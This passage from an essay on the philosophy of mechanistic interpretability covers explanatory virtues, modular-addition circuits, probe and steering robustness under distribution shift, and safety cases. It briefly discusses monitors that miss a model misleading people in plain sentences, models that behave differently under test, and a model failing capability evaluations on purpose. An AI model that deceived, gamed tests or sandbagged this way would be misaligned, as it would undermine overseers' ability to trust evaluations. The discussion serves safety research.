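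Telling scientists to believe the likeliest explanation doesn't help them, because they still have to find out which one that is. Lipton therefore held that scientists judge how likely an explanation is by its "loveliness", meaning how much understanding it would provide if it were true. A realist who follows Lipton has to show that lovelier explanations are true more often.

### What makes an explanation good

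Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to list the qualities that should count. They call a quality an explanatory virtue if it reliably indicates truth, and they draw their list from four accounts of explanation:

- Bayesian: the explanation makes the observed data probable and rules out much that could have happened instead. It also gets credit for connecting separate observations, and for being plausible before anyone looked at the data.
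- Kuhnian, after the historian Thomas Kuhn: the explanation is accurate, consistent, simple and broad in scope. It is also fruitful, meaning that it succeeds on data nobody had when they devised it.
- Deutschian, after the physicist David Deutsch: the explanation is falsifiable and hard to vary. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. Someone could swap in other gods and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace.
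- Nomological: the explanation appeals to general laws. That gases expand when heated is a law, whereas the baldness of everyone on a certain school board is a coincidence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these virtues to assess four interpretability methods. Clustering sorts inputs into groups and predicts that the network will treat the members of a group alike. It is testable and can be simple, but it describes no causal steps. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy, but their explanations are easy to vary because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without much justification. Circuit explanations describe causal steps and make testable predictions, but researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time, and there is no general law for predicting which circuits a network will have.

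Compact proofs work best for choosing between explanations that fit equally well. A researcher uses an explanation to prove that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a high share with a short calculation, so the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. Nobody yet knows how to make it work for large models.

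If two circuits fit the data equally well, they are equally accurate, and comparing their fruitfulness requires a new experiment. That leaves the virtues of simplicity, scope, lawfulness and being hard to vary. Van Fraassen would say these are reasons to use a theory, not to believe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also let researchers weight the virtues according to their goals. This makes sense for choosing a useful explanation, but a researcher's goals don't affect which circuit a network uses.

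### Odds of 8 to 1

Bayes' rule shows exactly where simplicity could enter. For circuits A and B,

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if A is right ÷ probability of the data if B is right).

If the circuits fit equally well, the fraction is 1 and the data don't change the odds. Which circuit is more probable then depends only on the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before the data.

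A description-length prior is a common way to favour simpler hypotheses. It gives a hypothesis that takes *L* bits to write down a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the probability. If A takes 20 bits and B takes 23, the prior odds are 2⁻²⁰ ÷ 2⁻²³ = 2³, or 8 to 1 in favour of A. One good experiment could easily reverse this. If its result is 40 times as probable under B as under A, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of B.

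The prior has a much larger effect on larger circuits. Picking out one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes about 7 bits. The smaller circuit that Wang and colleagues considered for the sentences about Mary and John leaves out ten heads, which saves about 70 bits, and it did at least as well on faithfulness. Applying the prior on that evidence alone would have put the odds against those ten heads at about 10²¹ to 1. Yet eight of them are the backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate the name movers. It is therefore risky to break a tie by simplicity when the explanations are tied only because nobody has run the other tests.

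The number of bits also depends on the language of the description. A step with its own symbol in one notation may need a paragraph in another, which is easily enough to reverse a three-bit difference.

### Does training prefer simple circuits?

Philosophers have long argued about whether nature is simple. A version of this question is easier to study in neural networks, because researchers can train the same kind of network repeatedly. Odds of 8 to 1 for circuit A over circuit B are right if, among trained networks that produce the observed evidence, A occurs eight times as often as B.

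Some well-known evidence that neural networks are biased towards simplicity doesn't help us choose between rival circuits. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks with randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions. But rival circuits for one behaviour compute the same function, at least on the inputs tested, so a bias towards simple functions doesn't favour either circuit.

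Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's weights, is more relevant. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that first memorise the answers to arithmetic problems and later switch to a general method. The general method needs smaller weights, and the switch did not happen without weight decay or some similar pressure. So training can favour a circuit because it needs smaller weights. Such a circuit may still take a researcher a long time to describe, and a method that fits on one line of a textbook may need large weights when built from neurons.

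In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which compressing the description of a network guarantees a more concise explanation suited to human readers. This is a good reason to look for short descriptions, but it isn't evidence that training produces the circuits they describe. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and that much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form. Until researchers know more about this, a figure like 8 to 1 is mostly a convention.

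Even a justified preference for simplicity might not settle on one explanation. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity did so for their small networks. For one network that computes XOR, they list 24 ways to read the same circuit as logic gates. All 24 use the same neurons and connections, so counting parts cannot separate them. They also ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. A description-length prior would make the explanation with the extra node less probable rather than rule it out, which seems more sensible, but readings of equal length would remain tied.

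### The best of a bad lot

The odds between two circuits don't show whether either is right. Suppose the odds favor circuit A over circuit B by 8 to 1, but there is a 50% chance that the network does something nobody has proposed. Circuit A then has a probability of 8/9 × 50%, or about 44%, so it is probably wrong even though it is by far the better candidate. This illustrates van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection that comparing candidates with each other can't show that the truth is among them.

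Lipton replied that van Fraassen concedes too much by allowing that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. Scientists rank theories with the help of background theories, so they could hardly rank well unless those were mostly true. They had earlier accepted the background theories as the best available, so the truth must often have been among the candidates they considered.

This reply works well for physics but is weaker for neural networks. Researchers can compare two circuits by changing activations and running the network, relying mostly on arithmetic and a complete list of the weights. They could therefore be excellent at ranking circuits without ever having thought of a correct one. In a tiny network, they can address this problem by listing every candidate of a certain kind, as Méloux and colleagues did, but the true account might still be of another kind.

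In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford objects that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that particles from all over a parent's body carry its traits to its offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. If scientists have kept missing such theories, they are probably missing some now.

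The usual reply is that far more people now search for alternatives, with much better instruments, so the failures of a few Victorian naturalists may not be a good guide to science today. This reply helps interpretability less than it helps physics, because interpretability is a young field and only a handful of groups may ever study a particular circuit, though one circuit has been studied for years.

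### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add on a "clock" with 113 numbers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized these but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

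Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to add angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°. The network does this on five circles at once, each with a different angle *w* between successive numbers. For inputs *a* and *b*, each circle gives a possible answer *c* a score proportional to

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

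which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

A weighted sum of these five terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Ablating any of the five frequencies clearly harmed the network's performance, while ablating everything else reduced its loss by 70%. The experiments ruled out the obvious rival explanation, that the network still relied on memorised sums, without any appeal to simplicity. They were not designed to distinguish this account from other ways of adding on a circle, because nobody had described any.

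### The clock and the pizza

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared an ordinary small transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to always give the two numbers equal weight. Both networks placed numbers on circles and made no mistakes. Zhong and colleagues argued that the ordinary network used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, but that the other used a new one. They named the first method the clock and the second the pizza.

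The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, this point lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which again means 2. But the halfway point moves towards the centre as the numbers get further apart, and if they are opposite each other it has no direction at all. The pizza score is therefore the clock score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. With a single circle, the right answer gets these scores:

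| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

A network can make up for the weak cases by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used new measurements to decide between the methods. In the network with fixed attention, they kept one circle at a time and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. In the ordinary network, the score for the right answer did not clearly depend on the distance between the numbers. The pizza method also treats its two inputs alike, so a small change to either number's vector should affect a score in the same way. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the similarity was 0.99 in the network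 with fixed attention and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

Simplicity would have been a poor guide, because the method that is simpler for a person was harder for these networks to compute. Zhong and colleagues describe the pizza as the less intuitive method, so a researcher might well have assumed that both networks used the clock. But the clock requires multiplication, whereas the pizza requires only absolute values, which these networks compute easily.

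Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task met Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, which the researchers left mostly unexplained. Yet later in 2023, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* proposed that only two families of circuits matter in modular addition: memorised answers and the trigonometric method of Nanda and colleagues. These may be the only two that matter in the networks it studied, but the list was already incomplete for the task in general.

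### Two accounts of shuffling

Researchers meanwhile tried to explain how networks combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing one reordering after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The numbers on a clock form a simpler group.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that a network turns each reordering into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Adding angles is then a special case in which the matrices are rotations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argued instead that such a network works by elimination. Each neuron is associated with a set of possible answers, such as all reorderings that move the first object to third place. If the right answer is outside the set,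 the neuron raises the scores of the answers outside it. With enough neurons, the right answer gets the highest score.

The matrix account had the wider scope, since it was meant to cover every finite group, including clocks. Interventions supported the elimination account, but neither consideration settled which account was right. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the elimination account could not hold, and the results still appeared to support it.

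Wu and colleagues found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. In their own account, a neuron tracks a small set of points, and every reordering of the objects only rearranges the points within that set. For four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Any such neuron automatically has the properties that both earlier teams noticed.

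They then tested the accounts with compact proofs on 100 networks trained to combine reorderings of five objects. The elimination account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The new account guaranteed 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Checking it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. They examined the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the new account.

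This is the closest an explanatory virtue came to deciding between rivals, because compact proofs favor short explanations. But an explanation's brevity counted in its favor only if the explanation also guaranteed something about the real network. Wu and colleagues add that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since a better way of turning that explanation into a proof might have succeeded.

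Their account also explains why the networks learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit for the common type needs at least 25 neurons, and one for the rare type needs 100. Across all the types, the smaller the minimum set of points, the more often the networks learned that type. This is good evidence for a prior that favours small circuits, as long as researchers measure size by the number of neurons and not by the length of their own descriptions.

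### One method after all?

The clock and the pizza have more in common than Zhong and colleagues had thought. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later described both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for instance, a number below 15 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers spaced roughly evenly around the clock face, and several groups together leave only one.

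This description unifies the clock and the pizza, but unifying two algorithms is easy if the description is abstract enough. The two algorithms for XOR are also the same if we say only that each computes two intermediate values and combines them. To show that the clock and the pizza are one method, researchers need to show that the networks agree on steps where the two accounts differ.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, did this for one important step. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and examined the inputs to the neurons after attention. The points for all pairs of numbers should lie on a circle if attention had already added the angles, as the clock account implies, but fill a disc if it had only averaged the two numbers. In both networks they filled a disc. Hundreds of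 newly trained networks showed a similar pattern, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not arise in practice.

Again, researchers used a new measurement to choose between the explanations, although they made it because they hoped to find a single method. The measurement is strong evidence against the claim that attention adds the angles, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' scores remain. The two networks seem to begin the same way and to differ in how strongly the distance between the numbers affects the result. They can be counted as using one method or two, depending on the level of detail.

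### Why circles, and when they are hard to see

Recent work also asks why training finds these methods. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron, the neuron's random starting values determine the winner, and weight decay later removes the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theories assume waves are the right way to describe the weights. Waves can solve the task, but this does not show that training must find them, so the paper tries to derive them from the training data. If such work succeeds, researchers could replace a conventional prior with one based on how networks learn.

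The algorithm a network appears to use can depend on how researchers describe its activations. Networks learn modular multiplication as well as they learn addition, but when researchers broke the activations for multiplication into the waves that had worked for addition, they found nearly all frequencies mixed together. This suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the mixing was an artefact of using the wrong waves.

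On a clock with 7 numbers, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, just as 12 does. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle, and the network's activations again involve only a few frequencies.

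Simplicity did help here, because researchers could use it to recognize that they had found a better description. Before they found it, a description-length prior would have counted against the right account, which looked complicated when described in terms of ordinary waves. This is the situation that worries Stanford, and it arose on one of the simplest tasks studied.

The record still gives realists some support. A reader of Nanda and colleagues in early 2023 would have been right to believe that their network placed numbers on circles at a few frequencies, a claim that survived every later revision. That reader would have been wrong to assume that other networks must do the same, and overconfident to consider the steps between the circles and the answer settled.

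## Does a tested explanation hold where it was not tested?

A developer who relies on an explanation usually needs it for inputs that nobody has tried, such as text in a new language, a longer conversation or a new kind of attack. Machine-learning researchers call a systematic difference between the old inputs and the new ones a distribution shift. Realists think an explanation holds under such a shift because it is true. If it describes how the network works, the network should go on working that way. Pragmatists reply that researchers can test the explanation on new kinds of input, whether or not it is true.

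### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranges three kinds of question as rungs of a ladder. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one. For example, in a language model that sometimes refuses harmful requests, *h* can stand for the model's activations at one layer and *y* for whether it refuses.

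- **Association.** Do certain activations go together with refusal? In symbols, is *p*(*y* | *h*) different from *p*(*y*)? An accurate probe shows that they do, but not that the layer computes refusal.
- **Intervention.** Does refusal become more or less common when researchers set the activations to a chosen value *h*′? They compare *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) with *p*(*y*), where "do" marks a value that the researchers impose. A difference answers the question for the tested prompts only, and leaves open whether refusal has other causes.
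- **Counterfactual.** One particular prompt got past the model's safeguards. Which change to the activations would have made the model refuse it? The answer holds for that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires an account of how the model works.

An explanation can hold on the second rung and fail on the third, because the average effect of an intervention doesn't determine its effect on each prompt. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts, and steering raises this to 60. Steering may have made the model refuse 20 prompts it used to answer and changed nothing else. Or it may have made the model refuse 40 prompts it used to answer and answer 20 it used to refuse.

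Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see the result. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, the researcher must know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

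The ladder ranks questions by kind, not by how widely their answers hold, so no rung guarantees that an explanation holds for untested inputs. Someone could have counterfactual evidence for a thousand prompts and still not know what the model will do with the next one.

### Do papers claim more than their methods show?

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. For each claim, they compared the rung of the method with the rung its wording suggested. For instance, a probe is a first-rung method, but the word "represents" counted as third-rung wording. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) used wording from a higher rung than the method. In 23 cases (12.4%), the gap was two rungs. The rate of claims worded above their method's rung averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

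These figures depend heavily on which model scores the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original scoring with human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus, then repeated it from fixed instructions. Their agreement on the rung of each claim's wording was 0.56, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This fell short of the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The models' ratings of their own confidence hardly agreed (0.11). One model found a gap in 34.4% of claims and another in 65.6%. Opus found one in 41.9% on its second scoring.

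Some of these gaps come from ordinary usage. When Joshi and colleagues excluded 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47.0%. Their scoring rules put "encodes" on the third rung, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. They stress that the study measures how readers could misunderstand claims and is not evidence that the findings are wrong. It also doesn't measure overreach to new inputs, because a claim can be extended from the tested prompts to all prompts without changing rung.

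### Passing a test for the wrong reason

Joshi and colleagues object to a purely pragmatic approach. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal.

A monitor with a perfect score on test conversations might be responding only to evasive phrasing. It would then miss a model that misleads people in plain, confident sentences. On this view, developers who know what the monitor responds to also know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is false.

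Pragmatists can accept this logic but deny that it requires knowing the mechanism. Rival explanations matter only where they predict different results relevant to the goal, so the developers can collect misleading answers in plain sentences and run the monitor on them. Better still, they can test it on a random sample of the conversations the model will actually have. If the monitor makes no mistakes in 3,000 of them, the developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%, even without knowing what it responds to.

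The realist's guarantees need testing too. A method may be able to separate sentiment from topic if the two sometimes vary independently, but only data from the new conditions can show whether they still do.

This reply works where developers can sample the conditions they care about, but not for attacks nobody has invented, failures too rare to turn up in a sample, or models that behave differently under test. In those cases, developers have to extrapolate from what they have observed. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The pragmatist also needs some reason to expect success to continue, which could be a mechanism or a good record in similar situations.

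### Probes in new conditions

Probes have a mixed record, and labelled features have not improved it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with probes trained directly on a model's activations, using changed test inputs for eight tasks. Three tasks used translated text, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two used harder published versions of a grammar test and a logic test. The probes trained directly on activations generally coped better with the changes.

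One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, which a language model had described as responding to mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On French text it scored 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Removing irrelevant features from the researchers' probes closed only a small part of the gap. The main problem was that the relevant features did not carry over.

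A realist can say that the feature's label was false, because the feature responded to an English phrase, and that anyone who had known this would not have used it on French. But nobody knew this before running the test, and the ordinary probe did better without a label. Joshi and colleagues treat the result as a failure of identification, since the training data did not determine which features should carry over. That may be right, but the same data did not determine how the ordinary probe would behave in French either, so a failure of identification doesn't explain why that probe did better.

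*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied ordinary probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task often did badly on another, especially when the answers were long. New probes trained on the second task could still do well, so the activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and with conversations of several turns.

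Some results do carry over to new conditions. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model has mixed up which obligation belongs to whom. The researchers trained the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. After each change, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested.

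### Steering vectors in new conditions

Steering can be unreliable even without a distribution shift. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for 36 behaviours, using multiple-choice questions about each. Each vector was the average difference in activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. On new questions of the same kind, adding the vector made the behaviour more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

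Steering worked best for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found, in several families of models, that simple measures of how well the two sets of activations separate are linked to how well steering works. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. These findings give the realist some support, because facts about the model's internals help predict where steering will fail.

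Other results from the same experiments support the realist less. Braun and colleagues made vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour were sometimes nearly perpendicular, yet no prompt type clearly outperformed the others. If such different directions work about equally well, a vector's success is weak evidence that it is the model's own direction for the behaviour.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted steering vectors for 36 writing styles from a model's answers to short questions, then applied them while the model wrote summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, though the tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because the two settings used different judges and scales.

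Results can also change with the model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models did not improve, and some got worse.

An explanation can hold on new cases and still be wrong. Yavuz's 12 neurons mattered almost as much on ten new questions as on the original ones. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 24%. But the neurons showed no sign of carrying information about particular capital cities, so the claim that they store capitals would have passed this transfer test despite being wrong.

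### Predicting mistakes from a known mechanism

The best evidence for the realist comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which used known mechanisms to predict whether a model's answers to unfamiliar prompts would be correct.

One task is to decide whether an item's price falls between two amounts. The proposed algorithm checks the price against the lower and upper limits and answers "yes" if it passes both checks. Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to find where Llama 3 8B Instruct carries the intermediate results.

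Their main method, counterfactual simulation, takes an intermediate result from a new prompt and copies it into runs on prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model used its usual algorithm to compute the result, the rest of the network should turn it into the answer that algorithm implies. The more often this happens, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer in advance.

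Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence and with a probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt. Again, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prompts | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in dollars (familiar) | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices in lira (new) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
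| Sentences like the one about Mary and John (familiar) | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| The same task in another language (new) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |

The ordinary probe was best on prices in dollars, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed. Across five tasks with two changes each, counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten cases, and its average score was 13.84% higher than the earlier methods'. Many places in the network allowed good predictions on familiar prompts. Few of them still did on new prompts, and those few were the places that had a causal effect on the answer.

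The method has limits. The researchers changed only the background of each task, so the correct algorithm stayed the same. On familiar exam questions from many subjects, where they knew little about the mechanism beyond how the model chooses a letter, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's confidence. The simulation also requires running the model on the new prompt, so it can detect that the mechanism has broken down but can't predict which prompts will break it.

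Some values in early layers had strong effects under interchange interventions but poorly predicted whether the model would answer new prompts correctly. The model probably computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to give the right answer.

A later study, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), found a smaller benefit. It examined when models correctly judge whether a program works. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the part of the activations with a known causal role was the most robust method when the language changed, with a lead of 0.04 on the same scale. For another model, no method was clearly ahead. Predictions did not transfer reliably from one set of test problems to another.

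Another success is harder to classify. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well, one that checks whether the brackets are properly nested and one that only counts them. Attention patterns on familiar sequences predicted which rule a network would follow on sequences where the two rules give different answers. But the patterns predicted the rule even when ablation suggested that the network did not rely on them. They seem to have been a sign of the mechanism rather than part of it, which would fit the empiricist view. A quarter of the attention heads of one type also behaved differently on the new sequences.

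### The same argument in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they apply the results of a trial to other patients. In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a causal claim in medicine, scientists normally need evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that connects the two. A correlation may have some other source, and a known mechanism may have no overall effect because another mechanism cancels it out. Critics point to treatments that worked before anyone could explain them, such as general anaesthetics, which doctors used for more than a century without knowing how they work.

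Even if mechanisms aren't needed to show that a treatment works in a trial, they might be needed to show that it will work elsewhere. The philosopher Daniel Steel has studied extrapolation from animals to people, which seems circular because to know that rats are a good guide to a substance's effects on humans, scientists would already have to know those effects. Steel's solution is to compare only the steps of the mechanism where the species are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. By comparing how the livers of all three species process it, researchers can argue that humans are more like rats in this respect, without giving it to people.

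Counterfactual simulation avoids the circle in a similar way. Huang and colleagues don't need to know whether the model's answer about lira is right, because they check whether one step still works as it did for dollars. Networks are much easier to study this way than patients, since researchers can repeat the check on every new prompt. Pragmatists also benefit, because they can run thousands of trials on a network in an afternoon.

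In 2013, Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, often comes from artificial laboratory conditions, and can mislead because mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. They still thought this knowledge could help with extrapolation if researchers dealt with these problems.

A trial of heart drugs shows why researchers should be cautious about extending an explanation beyond where it was tested. After a heart attack, people with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. In a large trial, researchers gave either one of two such drugs or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

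### How a nearly true account can fail

The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but their account left out something else that the drugs did. An explanation of a network can fail in the same way. Suppose the network answers "yes" when

3*x* + 0.1*z*

is positive and "no" when it is negative. On the tested inputs, *x* and *z* are each 1 or −1, independently and equally often. A researcher who reports that the sign of *x* decides the answer is right every time, and *x* accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the total. Now imagine a new kind of input on which *x* is −1 and *z* is 40. The total is −3 + 4 = 1, so the network answers "yes" where the researcher expects "no". The network hasn't changed, and the account was very nearly true of it.

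An explanation can also fail when the steps it describes still work. The input may never activate them, as happened with the French phrase for "living room", or a second route that was inactive during the tests may take over. A realist can reply that an explanation should state the range of conditions in which it holds. That is good advice, but researchers often discover the range only by testing outside it.

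Realists do have an advantage here if they know what their account leaves out. They can read every activation, so they can measure how much the omitted parts contribute to each new answer and stop trusting the account when that contribution grows. In the example, they would see 0.1*z* rise from 0.1 to 4 before relying on the prediction.

An explanation can also be useful for predicting when a behaviour will not carry over to new cases. OpenAI's researchers expected their bracket-counting model to fail on very long lists because, according to their explanation, the model took an average.

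### A comparison that could settle it

The comparison between counterfactual simulation and ordinary probes is a little unfair to pragmatists, who would label some prompts about lira and retrain the probe after the currency changed. An experiment could measure how many labelled examples the probe needs to catch up with counterfactual simulation. If 20 were enough, knowing the mechanism would save very little work wherever people can collect examples. If the probe needed 20,000, knowing the mechanism would be valuable even to someone who cares only about results.

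To test whether an explanation's truth is what helps people predict a network's behaviour on new inputs, experimenters would need networks whose mechanisms they already know, perhaps because they set the weights by hand. They could give one group of forecasters the true account and another group a false account that fits every test on familiar inputs equally well. A third group would get no account but could spend the same effort on its own tests of the network's behaviour. All three groups would then predict the network's answers to new inputs chosen by someone else, some much stranger than others.

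If realists are right, the group with the true account should do best, and its lead should grow as the inputs become stranger. If the group with the false account does just as well, the truth of the account is not what helps. If the third group also does as well, pragmatists can reasonably say that behavioural testing was enough.

The experimenters would have to make sure that the forecasters use the explanations they are given. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as forecasters can bypass an explanation and work out the answer themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared forecasters with and without a model's explanation of its own behaviour. The original model's explanations did not help. After the researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped weak forecasters but made strong ones worse. These explanations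 were a model's reports about itself, not accounts of circuits, but the results show why the experiment needs a group that gets no explanation.

Applying the result to a large language model would itself be an extrapolation. Following Steel, researchers would have to ask at which steps the large model is likely to work differently from the networks in the experiment.

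## What does a safety case need from an explanation?

Anyone who decides to release an AI model has to rely on some account of how it will behave in untested conditions. The model's safety case has to show that relying on that account is reasonable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace and car industries use them too, and AI developers have recently adopted them.

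A safety case uses an argument to connect evidence to a claim. The claim might be that a model cannot run a hacking campaign without help, and the evidence might be 200 failed attempts. The argument has to show why the attempts support the claim, for example because they resembled real campaigns and the model had the tools a hacker would give it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

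An explanation of a network's internals usually belongs in the argument, where it gives a reason to expect the same behaviour outside the tests. How good the explanation has to be depends on the claim.

### A capability below a limit

Some claims in a safety case are about the limits of what a model can do. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run an influence operation on its own. The result came from a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to help without the usual refusals, so the low score was not simply due to the model refusing.

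A claim like this needs the second grade of adequacy, which means correctly predicting the model's outputs on new inputs throughout a stated range. The developer needs to argue that the range includes the best prompts and tools a determined user would find, and that the model was trying to succeed, but doesn't need to know how the model plans a campaign or why its plans fail. A wide margin below the limit allows for some ordinary underestimation of the model's abilities, but not for a model that fails on purpose.

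A single success shows that a model has a capability, but repeated failures can't fully rule it out. In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for showing narrow limits on capability, but they don't accept them for limits on catastrophic capabilities, where a mistake would do far more harm.

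### A detector with a stated error rate

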